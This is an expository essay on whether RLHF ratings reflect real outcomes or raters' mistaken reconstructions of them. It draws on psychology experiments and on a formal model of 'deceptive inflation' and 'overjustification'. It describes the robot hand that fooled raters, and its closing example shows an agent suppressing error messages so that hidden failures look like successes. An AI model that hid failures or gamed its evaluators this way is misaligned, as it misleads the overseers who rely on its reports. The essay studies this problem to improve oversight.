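# Whether Human Feedback Rates Outcomes or the Evaluator's Reconstructed Picture of Them

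## How human ratings train a model, and what a rater sees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict which one a rater would choose. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. They use RLHF for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer from a chatbot. The ratings reflect what raters think the system did, and raters can be wrong about that.

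OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Instead it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which raters mistook for a grasp because it looked like one from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Training strengthens whatever movements earn good ratings, so the hand could "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without any intention to deceive.

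The post consists of an anecdote and an animation. OpenAI did not report how many raters took part or how many comparisons they got wrong, so the case shows that this can happen in real training, but not how common it is.

### From a choice to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a technical paper from the same year as the post, describes the full procedure behind it. An agent began by acting more or less at random in a simulated robot body or an Atari game. Each attempt produced a trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's states and actions. Software cut clips of one to two seconds from these trajectories and showed them to a rater two at a time. The rater chose the better clip, called a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the comparison. A preference pair is two outputs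 with a label marking the chosen one. Contractors did most of the rating, working from a task description of one or two sentences and spending three to five seconds on a typical pair.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. They adjusted it until the totals for the two clips in a pair predicted which one the rater had picked. The agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, trying variations and shifting towards those with higher predicted reward. Rating and training continued in a loop, with the improving agent producing new clips and the software sending raters the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. When Christiano and colleagues collected ratings only at the start, training could go badly wrong. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated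 the same rally endlessly.

The method requires little work from raters. Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent had about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. A mistake that the reward model learns from the ratings therefore also affects behaviour that no rater saw.

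For a language model, the pair is two answers to the same request. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same sequence of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising against it, usually with a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. Some interfaces ask raters for more than a choice. Lambert's RLHF textbook chapter, *Preference Data*, gives the example of an eight-point scale on which raters of an early Anthropic model recorded how much better one answer was. Training still reduced each answer to "chosen" or "rejected". The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be false.

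In 2026 developers train models on mathematics and code largely with automatic checks, such as a known answer or a set of tests. They use preferences when there is no right answer, as Lambert puts it in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. AI judges supply many of those preferences, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. How much AI and human preference data goes into the latest models is not public.

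### The choice rule

The link between choices and rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater picks output A over output B:

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

G is the return, the total reward of an output. The function σ turns the difference in return between A and B into the probability that a rater picks A, and a larger β makes raters respond more sharply to that difference. When β = 1, the rater picks A half the time if the returns are equal, 73% of the time if A's is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. When β = 3, a difference of 1 is enough for 95%.

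Training applies the formula in reverse, estimating returns from the raters' choices. If raters pick A over B in 73% of comparisons, the fit places A's return one unit above B's. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that, with unlimited comparisons, the choice frequencies determine the return of every possible trajectory up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best. The proof assumes that the rater sees the whole trajectory.

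### Outcome, observation and reconstructed picture

The raters of the robot hand saw only a flat video from a single camera, not the whole trajectory. That video is the observation. The outcome is what the system did in the three-dimensional simulation, where the fingers and ball were not touching. The reconstructed picture is what the raters came to believe, that the hand was holding the ball. Casper and colleagues attribute the failure to the two-dimensional rendering, in which raters could not tell a hand moving towards the object from one moving into their line of sight.

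Suppose, for illustration, that a true grasp is worth 1, hovering is worth 0, and β = 1. A rater who saw the outcome would choose the grasp 73% of the time. If the two clips look alike, the rater picks each half the time, and the reward model learns that grasping and hovering are equally good, which leaves the agent no incentive to learn the harder movement. The error is worse if the hover looks like a perfect grasp worth 1 and the other clip shows a genuine but clumsy attempt that is worth 0.5 and looks it. Raters then prefer the hover 62% of the time, and the reward model ranks the two in the wrong order. In each case the raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule, but they apply it to what the clips appear to show rather than to what happened.

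Christiano and colleagues ran into the same gap elsewhere in their experiments. The standard versions of their robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters could not be expected to care about torque because it does not show up on video, so the researchers removed the penalty from the tasks' official scores. That was sensible in a benchmark meant to compare human feedback with a known reward, but outside a benchmark, large torques still wear out motors.

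Clips also leave out whatever came before and after them. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on real human ratings never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the game's short clips were confusing and hard to judge. When raters judge a software agent, they may not see most of its work. Lang and colleagues point out that people give ChatGPT a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages it consulted. Even when a short written answer is entirely on screen, Casper and colleagues argue, limits on time, attention or care can leave a rater in effect with a partial view. A rater who skims a sentence has to get their idea of what it said from something other than the text.

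### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to collect more ratings. Whether this works depends on whether the mistakes are independent, as they are when the error is noise. Suppose five raters judge the same pair of outputs, and each has an independent 30% chance of picking the worse one. The majority is wrong only when three or more of them err, which happens about 16% of the time. With 25 such raters, the figure drops below 2%.

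Now suppose all five raters watch the hand from the same camera and see the same illusion. The majority is wrong every time, and adding a hundred more raters would not correct the label. This is systematic error, an error that many raters make in the same direction. Measuring agreement between raters, a common check on data quality, doesn't reveal this error, because raters agree most when the illusion is strongest.

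Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels that average their members' scores. If k judges have biases that vary around a common level with correlation ρ, averaging reduces that variation only as much as it would for k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. Averaging still cuts their random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's scores look steadier but remain almost as biased as one person's. It does not reduce any bias at the common level. Arbuzov assumed the correlation of 0.9 for illustration, and the correlation among raters of AI outputs has to be measured.

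RLHF often doesn't use a panel of raters. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard pipeline is based on the assumption that one rating per pair is enough. The averaging happens later, when the reward model is fitted to thousands of pairs at once and random errors on similar pairs cancel out. Systematic errors remain because they recur wherever the same misleading appearance does, and the reward model learns them like any other pattern in the data.

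Practitioners tend not to worry much about this. The publisher Manning, summarising a textbook chapter on AI feedback, describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated preference data as low in noise and high in bias. If that is right, developers can fix most rater error by paying for more ratings. Casper and colleagues are less sure, and note that raters can make correlated mistakes. For example, people told to select text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to favour evasive or empty answers. The simulated hand is also a small counterexample, though one camera angle in one simulation can't show how biased human ratings are in general.

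### Three readings of a rating

Behind the disagreement about noise lies a disagreement about what a rating is.

Most engineering practice treats a human rating as a noisy measurement of the outcome. Christiano and colleagues modeled this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the difference between the clips. With a return difference of 1, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-return clip is then 71% instead of 73%, and it never exceeds 95%. These random answers weaken the preference for the better clip but never reverse the ranking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize the noisy-measurement assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but accept that it can be a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views.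 Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions.

Lang and colleagues treat a rating as a sound report on the outcome the rater believes occurred. They keep the Bradley-Terry rule but change its input. Their rater forms a belief about the trajectory from the observation and chooses by the return expected under that belief. Such a rater reasons well but may still be badly wrong about the world. They acknowledge that real people do not follow the choice rule this neatly. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those their model predicts.

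Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no preference until they are asked for one. They draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who held that people build preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One of their examples bears directly on how developers collect data: people sometimes prefer A to B in a direct choice and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. Wu calls this building of preferences the "preference construction problem" and cites choice blindness as evidence, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise treats ratings as survey answers, which depend on how the survey is designed. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum, from answers with no preference behind them to firm and stable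 ones, and expect answers near the weak end to be most common on questions about values.

The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If ratings are noisy measurements, more raters will help. If raters report faithfully on a mistaken belief, they need a better view of the outcome, such as the one the white lines provided in the case of the hand. If asking the question produces the preference, a better view may change little, and it makes more sense to work on the wording, the order of the answers and the response scale. All three problems can also affect a single rater, who might misjudge what an agent did, improvise an opinion about it and then click the wrong button. The recorded label looks the same whichever problem occurred, so telling them apart takes experiments that keep the outcome fixed while varying what the rater sees or how the question is asked.

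## Laboratory studies of perception, reading and memory

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind for decades, using striped patches, trick questions and short films. The experiments show how a person's picture of a thing can differ from the thing itself. Nobody in them rated an AI system, so their implications for raters are predictions.

People often use the word "perception" for four different processes: low-level perception, attention, memory and inference. Suppose a rater approves a generated photograph in which one hand has six fingers. The error was in low-level perception if the rater saw only a blur at the edge of vision, which the visual system completed as an ordinary hand. If the hand was in clear view but the rater was busy checking the face, the error was in attention. If the rater noticed the extra finger but forgot it while studying a second picture, the error was in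 memory. If the rater saw six shapes and concluded that one must be a shadow, the error was in inference. Enlarging the picture would help a rater who saw only a blur, but probably not one who mistook a finger for a shadow.

### Filling-in at the blind spot

Each eye has a patch with no light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves it. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes how to find it. The viewer closes the left eye, looks at a cross with the right eye from about 40 centimetres, and moves their head slowly until a black disc to the right of the cross vanishes. The visual system completes the region from what surrounds it, so no hole appears where the disc was. Psychologists call this filling-in. According to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, early visual areas do interpolate, which makes filling-in a case of low-level perception. The philosopher Daniel Dennett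 had argued instead that the brain only labels such a region and adds nothing to it.

Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested whether people discount what they have filled in. Participants looked at a central cross on a screen while a striped patch appeared on each side. A patch could have a small inset at its centre with stripes at right angles to the rest. Participants pressed a button to pick the patch with unbroken stripes.

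Shutter glasses let the researchers show each patch to one eye only. The left eye has its blind spot on the left, where the right eye sees normally, so the researchers could put the centre of one patch inside a blind spot and leave the other patch in full view. The inset was about half the size of the blind spot, so a participant saw unbroken stripes in the blind spot whether or not the patch had an inset.

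On the critical trials, both patches looked unbroken and one was partly filled in. The sensible choice was the patch in full view, since only the other could contain an unseen inset. The 24 people in the first experiment favoured the filled-in patch by 15%, although Ehinger and colleagues had expected them to choose the patch in full view or split evenly. Participants answered correctly 98.8% of the time when an inset was visible, so they had understood the task.

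Four more experiments tested other explanations. The blind spot lies on the temple side of each eye's view, where vision is somewhat sharper, so participants might have preferred that side for reasons unrelated to filling-in. They preferred it by only 6.6% for patches above the blind spot, against 12.5% at the blind spot in the same experiment, and by only 3% to 5% for patches beside it, against 13%. When the researchers asked for the patch *with* the inset, participants favoured the one in full view by 7.7%, which rules out a simple habit of picking the blind-spot side. The last experiment tested whether participants could have learned to expect unbroken stripes in the blind spot because they never see an inset there. The researchers removed all visible insets from the location above the blind spot as well, and the preference there was still only 5.8%, against 14.5% at the blind spot.

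In the pooled experiments where participants had to choose unbroken stripes, the preference was 13.8%, with a 95% interval from 10.8% to 16.8%. The effect is well replicated but narrow. Of 175 recruits, 56 failed a screening test, and 100 remained in the analysis. Nobody knows why the preference arises. Ehinger and colleagues suggest that the brain's guess is less noisy than real seeing because the blind spot receives no signal that could conflict with it, but they call this vague and speculative. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* describes similar overconfidence in dim light, when people fill in the centre of their gaze.

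Raters have both eyes open and move them, so the blind spot itself will rarely distort a rating. But raters might similarly fail to discount information they have filled in. If so, a rater whose log jumps from "running tests" to "done" will be about as sure that the tests ran as a rater who watched them run. The analogy is distant, because a belief about software is an inference, unlike the perception of a striped patch. The effect may not even extend to other gaps in vision, since *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* reports weaker filling-in at artificial gaps of the same size and distance from the centre of gaze.

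### Gaps that people can see

In amodal completion, people perceive an object as whole although something in front hides part of it, as when a cat behind a fence looks like one cat rather than a row of slices. The evidence on this goes against the blind-spot result. In an online study, *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) showed people a short line that was whole, had a gap in the middle, or had a disc covering the middle. A further version used an illusory line. Participants judged the line and then reported their confidence.

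In the first experiment, 46 people judged which way the line tilted. They judged the covered line as accurately as the whole one, but with less confidence. In the second, 37 people judged whether two halves of a line were out of alignment. They said the halves were misaligned on 67% of trials when they could see the join, 44% when there was a gap and 32% when a disc covered it. Completion pushed them towards seeing a straight line, but their confidence also fell.

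The third experiment was closest to the blind-spot task. Its 55 participants reported whether the middle of the line ran straight on or turned by ninety degrees, which nobody could know when the middle was missing. They answered "turned" 66% of the time with an open gap and 34% of the time with a disc over the gap. They were more confident about the whole line in over 90% of comparisons, but this figure is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only participants who chose the whole line more than 68% of the time. The first two experiments are more reliable evidence because their results were similar when nobody was excluded.

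Baykan and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people can see that something is missing, since a disc over a line is visible and the blind spot is not. They also cite an experiment in which people estimated how many objects a partly covered scene contained. Participants underestimated the number behind the cover, yet were as confident as they were with uncovered scenes. They could see the cover but apparently didn't allow for whole objects hidden behind it.

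This predicts that raters will be cautious about a cropped screenshot or a log with a line reading "200 lines omitted", but not when the same material is missing without a mark. It also predicts that raters who see the mark will underestimate how much could have gone wrong in those 200 lines. Researchers could test this easily by showing raters the same agent log with and without the mark and asking how sure they are.

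### Differences that attention filters out

Besides filling in what an observation lacks, people can miss things in clear view when their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and its rate depends on the display. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a filmed basketball game while a person in a gorilla costume, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that participants missed the intruder 46% of the time, compared with 79% in an earlier version by Neisser and Becklen that used transparent films laid over one another. In a much sparser display by Mack and Rock, people compared the arms of a cross, and 25% missed a small black square beside it.

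Experts also miss things when their attention is elsewhere. *Some See It, Some Don't* cites pilots who overlooked aircraft on the runway while reading information projected onto the windshield, and radiologists who searched scans for lung nodules and missed much larger abnormalities. How likely a person is to notice an object depends on its size, its colour, its distance from where they are attending, and how demanding their main task is.

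*Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019) reports three experiments, with 283, 756 and 488 people, in which keeping an unexpected object visible two or three times as long barely raised the chance that people noticed it. Those who did notice it did so soon after it appeared. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can retain some sensitivity to objects they fail to notice. But a rater can hardly mark an output down for something they don't know they saw.

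Suppose raters compare two recordings of an agent booking a flight and are instructed to check the date and the price. In one recording, the agent also ticks a box for travel insurance. The prediction is that many raters will follow the date and price and miss the insurance, so it won't affect their comparison. Because they all have the same instructions, they will tend to miss the same thing, which would make the error systematic.

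Change blindness is the failure to notice a change between two views, and it can happen even when people are looking for one. In the standard demonstration, which Ronald Rensink and colleagues published in 1997, two versions of a photograph alternate with a brief blank between them. Viewers often need many alternations to find a change that is obvious once someone points it out. Without the blank, the change would cause a flicker at one spot and draw the eye there. The blank makes the whole screen flicker, so viewers have to compare what they see with what they remember, one part at a time.

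Two images side by side pose much the same problem. The eye takes in fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and vision is largely suppressed while the eye jumps from one image to the other. Each jump therefore acts like the blank, and raters can compare only what they held in memory across it. When judging preference pairs, they should miss small differences in the background of two images, or one altered clause in two long answers, and choose based on what they did notice. This only adds noise if the overlooked flaws are equally common on both sides, but raters will overrate a model that reliably makes its errors in the background. Gaze recordings of people judging edited images can test this prediction more directly.

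### Readers who repair the text

Reading, like looking at an image, is a series of samples, even though every word is on the page. Skilled readers of English pause for about a quarter of a second at a time and skip roughly 30% of words on the first pass, according to research summarised in *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik, 2024). They usually identify a skipped word from the corner of the eye while looking at the one before it, so skipping a word does not necessarily mean failing to read it.

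Huang and Staub (2021) open *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* with a paragraph of Hemingway in which they have repeated a "the", omitted a "to" and swapped two words. Many skilled readers miss at least one of these errors. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen gave 51 students sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet" and asked after each whether anything was wrong with it. The students noticed a repeated "the" on 46% of trials, a missing "the" on 68% and a repeated noun on 90%. They wrongly reported an error in 3% of correct sentences.

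Students missed some of the repetitions because their eyes skipped one of the two words, but even when they had looked directly at both, they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. They answered 93% of comprehension questions on other sentences correctly, so they weren't reading carelessly. Staub and colleagues think readers attribute the apparent repetition to their own eye movements, since the eyes often land on a "the" that the reader has already identified. They add that people who don't expect questions about errors may miss more repetitions.

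A stray "the" does no harm to the meaning. Other repairs do. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested a theory that treats reading as communication over a noisy channel: writers make slips, readers misread, and a good reader works back to what the writer probably meant. In symbols,

P(intended | read) is proportional to P(intended) × P(read | intended)

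The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the sentence the reader saw. It is higher when people are more likely to mean the intended sentence, and when a slip could more easily have turned it into the words on the page.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" could be literal, or the writer could have left out a "to" before "the daughter". Suppose, for illustration, that a writer means the daughter to get the candle 99% of the time, and that writers drop a needed "to" in 2% of sentences. A slip then has a weight of 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02, and the literal meaning has a weight of about 0.01, so a slip is about twice as likely. In "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", a slip would mean that the writer added a stray "to". If that happens once in a thousand sentences, the chance of a slip is only 9%.

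Gibson and colleagues asked readers questions such as whether the candle received something. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) gives their accuracy as about 50% when "to" was missing, 60% when an extra "to" was present, and nearly 100% for sensible sentences. The difference between a missing and an extra "to" is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the example. Readers also took odd sentences more literally when the experiment contained many of them, and less literally when it contained more errors.

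Researchers dispute whether these readers misperceived anything. Huang and Staub point out that the question itself may prompt people to look for a sensible answer. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Cutter and colleagues describe, readers made the usual misinterpretations and then reproduced the sentences with 99% accuracy, so they had the words right and were making an inference about the writer. Cutter and colleagues' own eye-tracking suggests that perception contributes too, because where readers looked was related to whether they mentally supplied or removed the "to". Huang and Staub also report that when readers miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it, which is hard to explain if readers see the error first and correct it afterwards.

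One related claim has failed to replicate. Levy and colleagues reported in 2009 that readers keep some doubt about words they have already passed, for example whether an "at" might have been an "as". Cutter, Filik and Paterson (2022), in *Do readers maintain word-level uncertainty during reading?*, repeated the study with a preregistered plan and more statistical power. They did not find the effect, and their analysis gave evidence against it. Many experiments have found the misinterpretations themselves, within limits. In five experiments with German sentences, Bader and Meng found that readers answering questions would mentally swap small words such as *der* and *den*, but only when that produced a more common sentence structure, and they did not swap nouns. Readers did often swap nouns when they were asked to correct the sentences.

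The noisy-channel theory predicts that raters of text will repair an answer as they read it and then rate the repaired version. This should happen most when the sensible statement is one small word away from the printed one, as when an answer about a medicine leaves the "not" out of "do not exceed four tablets a day". Experiments on "the" and "to" can't establish how reliably readers notice a missing "not", but people do misread negation. Many readers take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as sound advice, although it literally means that one should ignore all head injuries. The theory also predicts that raters who have recently seen many false answers will read the next one more literally. If so, planting known errors among the items might improve raters' reading as well as test it.

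### Knowing the fact and missing the error

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. In the original 1981 study of this "Moses illusion", Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but still got such answers 52% of the time. People miss a wrong name when it is related in meaning to the right one, and the effect disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon.

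Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people play along or don't care. They gave 914 participants in four experiments 40 trivia questions each, half of them distorted in this way. The answer options always included one for unanswerable questions. Participants still gave the "Moses" answer to between 39% and 53% of distorted questions across the experiments. In one experiment, the researchers later checked whether participants knew the correct names, and the rate was 52% for the questions where they did.

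Paying participants for accuracy made little difference. In two of the experiments, some participants gained 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one. Their Moses answers fell from 9.6 to 8.1 out of 20 in one experiment and from 8.2 to 7.5 in the other, where the drop was not statistically significant. The drop was reliable when both experiments were pooled, but participants chose "don't know" more often rather than giving more correct answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about four euros for each Moses answer they prevented.

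Speckmann and Unkelbach favour explaining the Moses illusion by partial matching: a question that fits a stored fact well enough brings up the answer before the reader has checked every term. On this account, the illusion arises in memory and comprehension. It predicts that a rater will pass an answer that credits a discovery to the wrong physicist of the right period, even if the rater knows the right one and earns a bonus for accuracy, but will catch an answer that credits it to a footballer. Other research they review found that experts missed fewer such errors, as did people reading text that was harder to process. The fluent prose that chatbots normally produce may therefore make these errors harder for raters to notice.

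### Memory for long answers and long episodes

By the time raters choose between two long answers, they are judging partly from memory, and people remember meaning better than wording. In 1971 John Bransford and Jeffery Franks read people sentences that each contained some of the ideas in a longer sentence, such as one about ants in a kitchen eating sweet jelly from a table. In a later recognition test, people were most confident that they had heard the longer sentence, which nobody had read to them. They had combined the ideas from the separate sentences and remembered the combination. If raters do the same, they will credit an answer with a connection that it never makes, such as a stated causal link between two facts that it only lists. The effect should be weaker for short answers that stay on screen together.

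A recording of an agent at work is more like an episode than a sentence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its end. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the first demonstrations. In one trial, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same for 60 seconds and then kept the hand in for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, people tended to choose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman in which people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching film clips, then rated each clip as a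 whole. The average of the peak and the end was the best predictor of the overall rating.

A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, also found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration or beginning. In research on a demanding mental task, *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that average discomfort, as well as the peak and the end, explained part of the remembered rating. The peak-end rule does worse for whole days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which the average feeling over the day best predicted the later judgement and people largely ignored the end. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on ratings of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

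The peak-end rule predicts that a rater who watches a whole recording of an agent's work and then gives a single score will put too much weight on the final screen and the most dramatic moment, and too little on how long everything else took. An agent that wanders for twenty minutes and finishes with a tidy summary should score nearly as well as one that went straight to the answer. Any such effect would be modest, because watching software fill in a spreadsheet is much less intense than holding a hand in cold water, as participants did in one test of the rule, and the rater is judging the agent's performance rather than their own discomfort. Asking raters about each stage of the task separately might reduce the effect.

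### Whether raters would do better

These experiments arguably make people look worse than they are, because filling in what is missing usually gives the right answer. Stripes that enter the blind spot normally continue out the other side, and a writer who leaves out a "to" normally meant to include it. Peter König, the senior author of the blind-spot study, called filling-in "normally accurate enough" in a statement reported by IFLScience. Roger Levy, who helped develop the noisy-channel account of reading, told Medical Xpress (*Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*, 2013) that without constant error correction people couldn't "operate effectively in the world". A rater who never filled anything in would be slow and would penalise answers for trivial slips.

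Researchers also design their materials to make completion fail. Ehinger and colleagues fitted the inset inside the blind spot, and half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were traps. The resulting error rates measure how often people miss a trap, not how often a rating is wrong. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a wrong name, as in the Moses illusion, and raters miss half of them, only 1% of answers get undeserved credit. But that calculation assumes the share of traps stays at 2%, and training can make misleading cases more common, as it did with OpenAI's simulated hand.

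Raters can also look again, which laboratory participants often can't. In the blind-spot experiments, the software aborted a trial if the participant's gaze strayed from the cross, and one direct look at the patch would have revealed the inset. A rater can zoom in, scroll back or replay a clip. This difference is a strong objection to applying the visual results to raters, but a weaker objection to applying the reading results. Staub and colleagues' students chose when to remove each sentence from the screen and knew they would be asked about errors, yet they still missed more than half of the repeated "the"s. They could have reread the sentence, but nothing about it had struck them as wrong. Records of real rating sessions would be needed to show how much text raters skip and how often they go back.

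## Mathematical models of a rater who sees only part

The laboratory studies suggest ways a rater's picture of an outcome can go wrong. Lang and colleagues assume this picture may be wrong, for whatever reason, and work out what RLHF would then train an AI system to do. The same mathematics therefore applies to a rater who skims a sentence and to one who reads a log with missing lines.

### The value of an observation

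In their model, an agent produces a trajectory s with a true return G(s), and the rater sees an observation o. The belief B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to trajectory s after seeing o. It doesn't have to be reasonable, since the main proofs allow any belief whose probabilities add up to 1. The rater values the observation at the average return they expect under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all trajectories s

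Suppose a rater sees an empty log. They think there is a 70% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it failed and hid the error, which is worth −4. They value the log at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2. Expected values like this one replace the true returns in the Bradley-Terry rule.

Standard RLHF has no term for the rater's belief. It treats each choice as a comparison of the trajectories themselves, so it gives every trajectory the value of the observation that the trajectory produces. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return, G_obs. Training then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs. Two averages therefore describe any policy π:

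J(π) = the average true return G of the trajectories that π produces

J_obs(π) = the average observation return G_obs of the same trajectories

J is how good the policy is, and J_obs is how good it looks to the rater. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, both maximise J_obs.

This result requires each trajectory to always produce the same observation. A log that loses lines at random would violate this requirement. Suppose, with β = 1, that a trajectory produces an observation valued at 3 half the time and one valued at −3 the other half. Against an alternative worth 1, raters would choose it 88% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, or 45% overall. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 45% into a value of 0.8 rather than the average of 0, because σ is nonlinear.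 Standard RLHF would then maximise something other than J_obs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

If G_obs is higher than G, the rater overestimates the trajectory by the difference. If it is lower, the rater underestimates it. Averaging both kinds of error over a policy's trajectories gives

J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

The main theorem follows from this equation. Let π* be the truly best policy and π_obs the policy that standard RLHF selects, and suppose that π_obs has a lower J than π*. RLHF selects the policy that looks best, so the J_obs of π_obs is at least as high as that of π*. Since J_obs and J differ only by the two error terms, π_obs must have more overestimation than π*, less underestimation, or both.

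Lang and colleagues call a policy deceptively inflating if it increases overestimation and looks better than the best policy. They call it overjustifying if it reduces underestimation but lowers true value. They prove that any worse policy RLHF selects does at least one of these, unless the best policy ties with it for looking best. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem as an inequality. For example, if the selected policy's true value is 10 below the best policy's, the rater's net error must favour the selected policy by at least 10.

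Scott Emmons, who worked on the theorem, illustrated both failures in Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with a child whose parents have told them to clean the house. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. A child who keeps detouring through the living room so that the parents watching television will see the broom is overjustifying. This gives the parents accurate information, but it disturbs them and makes the cleaning take longer.

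Neither definition refers to intentions. Emmons said the researchers deliberately left out any claim about what the agent knows or plans, because an agent can find behaviour that misleads raters through trial and error alone. The hovering robot hand meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

Both definitions depend on the comparison with the best policy. Filan pointed out that if the best policy happened to tell the rater a great deal, a policy that told them less could count as deceptive. Emmons thought the definition could use another sensible reference policy instead, but he believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary one.

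The term "overjustification" also covers cases in which the agent shows the rater nothing extra. In one of the paper's examples, the best action looks the same as a terrible one. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are worth 10 and −20 and that the rater thinks them equally likely, so both look worth −5. The rater then prefers an action that is worth 4 and looks worth 3. Deception doesn't explain this preference, since the rater underrates that action too, but the action is still worth 6 less than the best one.

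Filan wondered whether overjustification is always bad, since someone who worries about an AI system's mistakes might willingly give something up for more information about what it is doing. One answer is that G should include the value of that information. An agent that kept a long log would then count as overjustifying only if the log's drawbacks outweighed its value to the agent's overseers.

### An installation that may fail

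This example is adapted from the paper, with illustrative numbers. An agent can skip installing a program or try to install it, and an attempt succeeds half the time. If it tries, it can log errors normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppressing them lowers the true return by 1, whether or not the installation works. A rater who sees a success message assumes normal logging. A rater who sees an empty log assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it having skipped the task.

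| What the agent does | Result | True return | Observation | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs errors normally | Success | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Logs errors normally | Failure | −3 | Error message | −3 |
| Hides errors | Success | 5 | Success message | 6 |
| Hides errors | Failure | −4 | Empty log | −4p |
| Skips the task | Nothing installed | 0 | Empty log | −4p |

Normal logging is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, and raters see it as worth 1.5. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5, but it looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4p) = 3 − 2p. Hiding therefore looks better whenever p is below 0.75. Even raters who think an empty log probably conceals a failure (p = 0.6) will train the agent to conceal failures.

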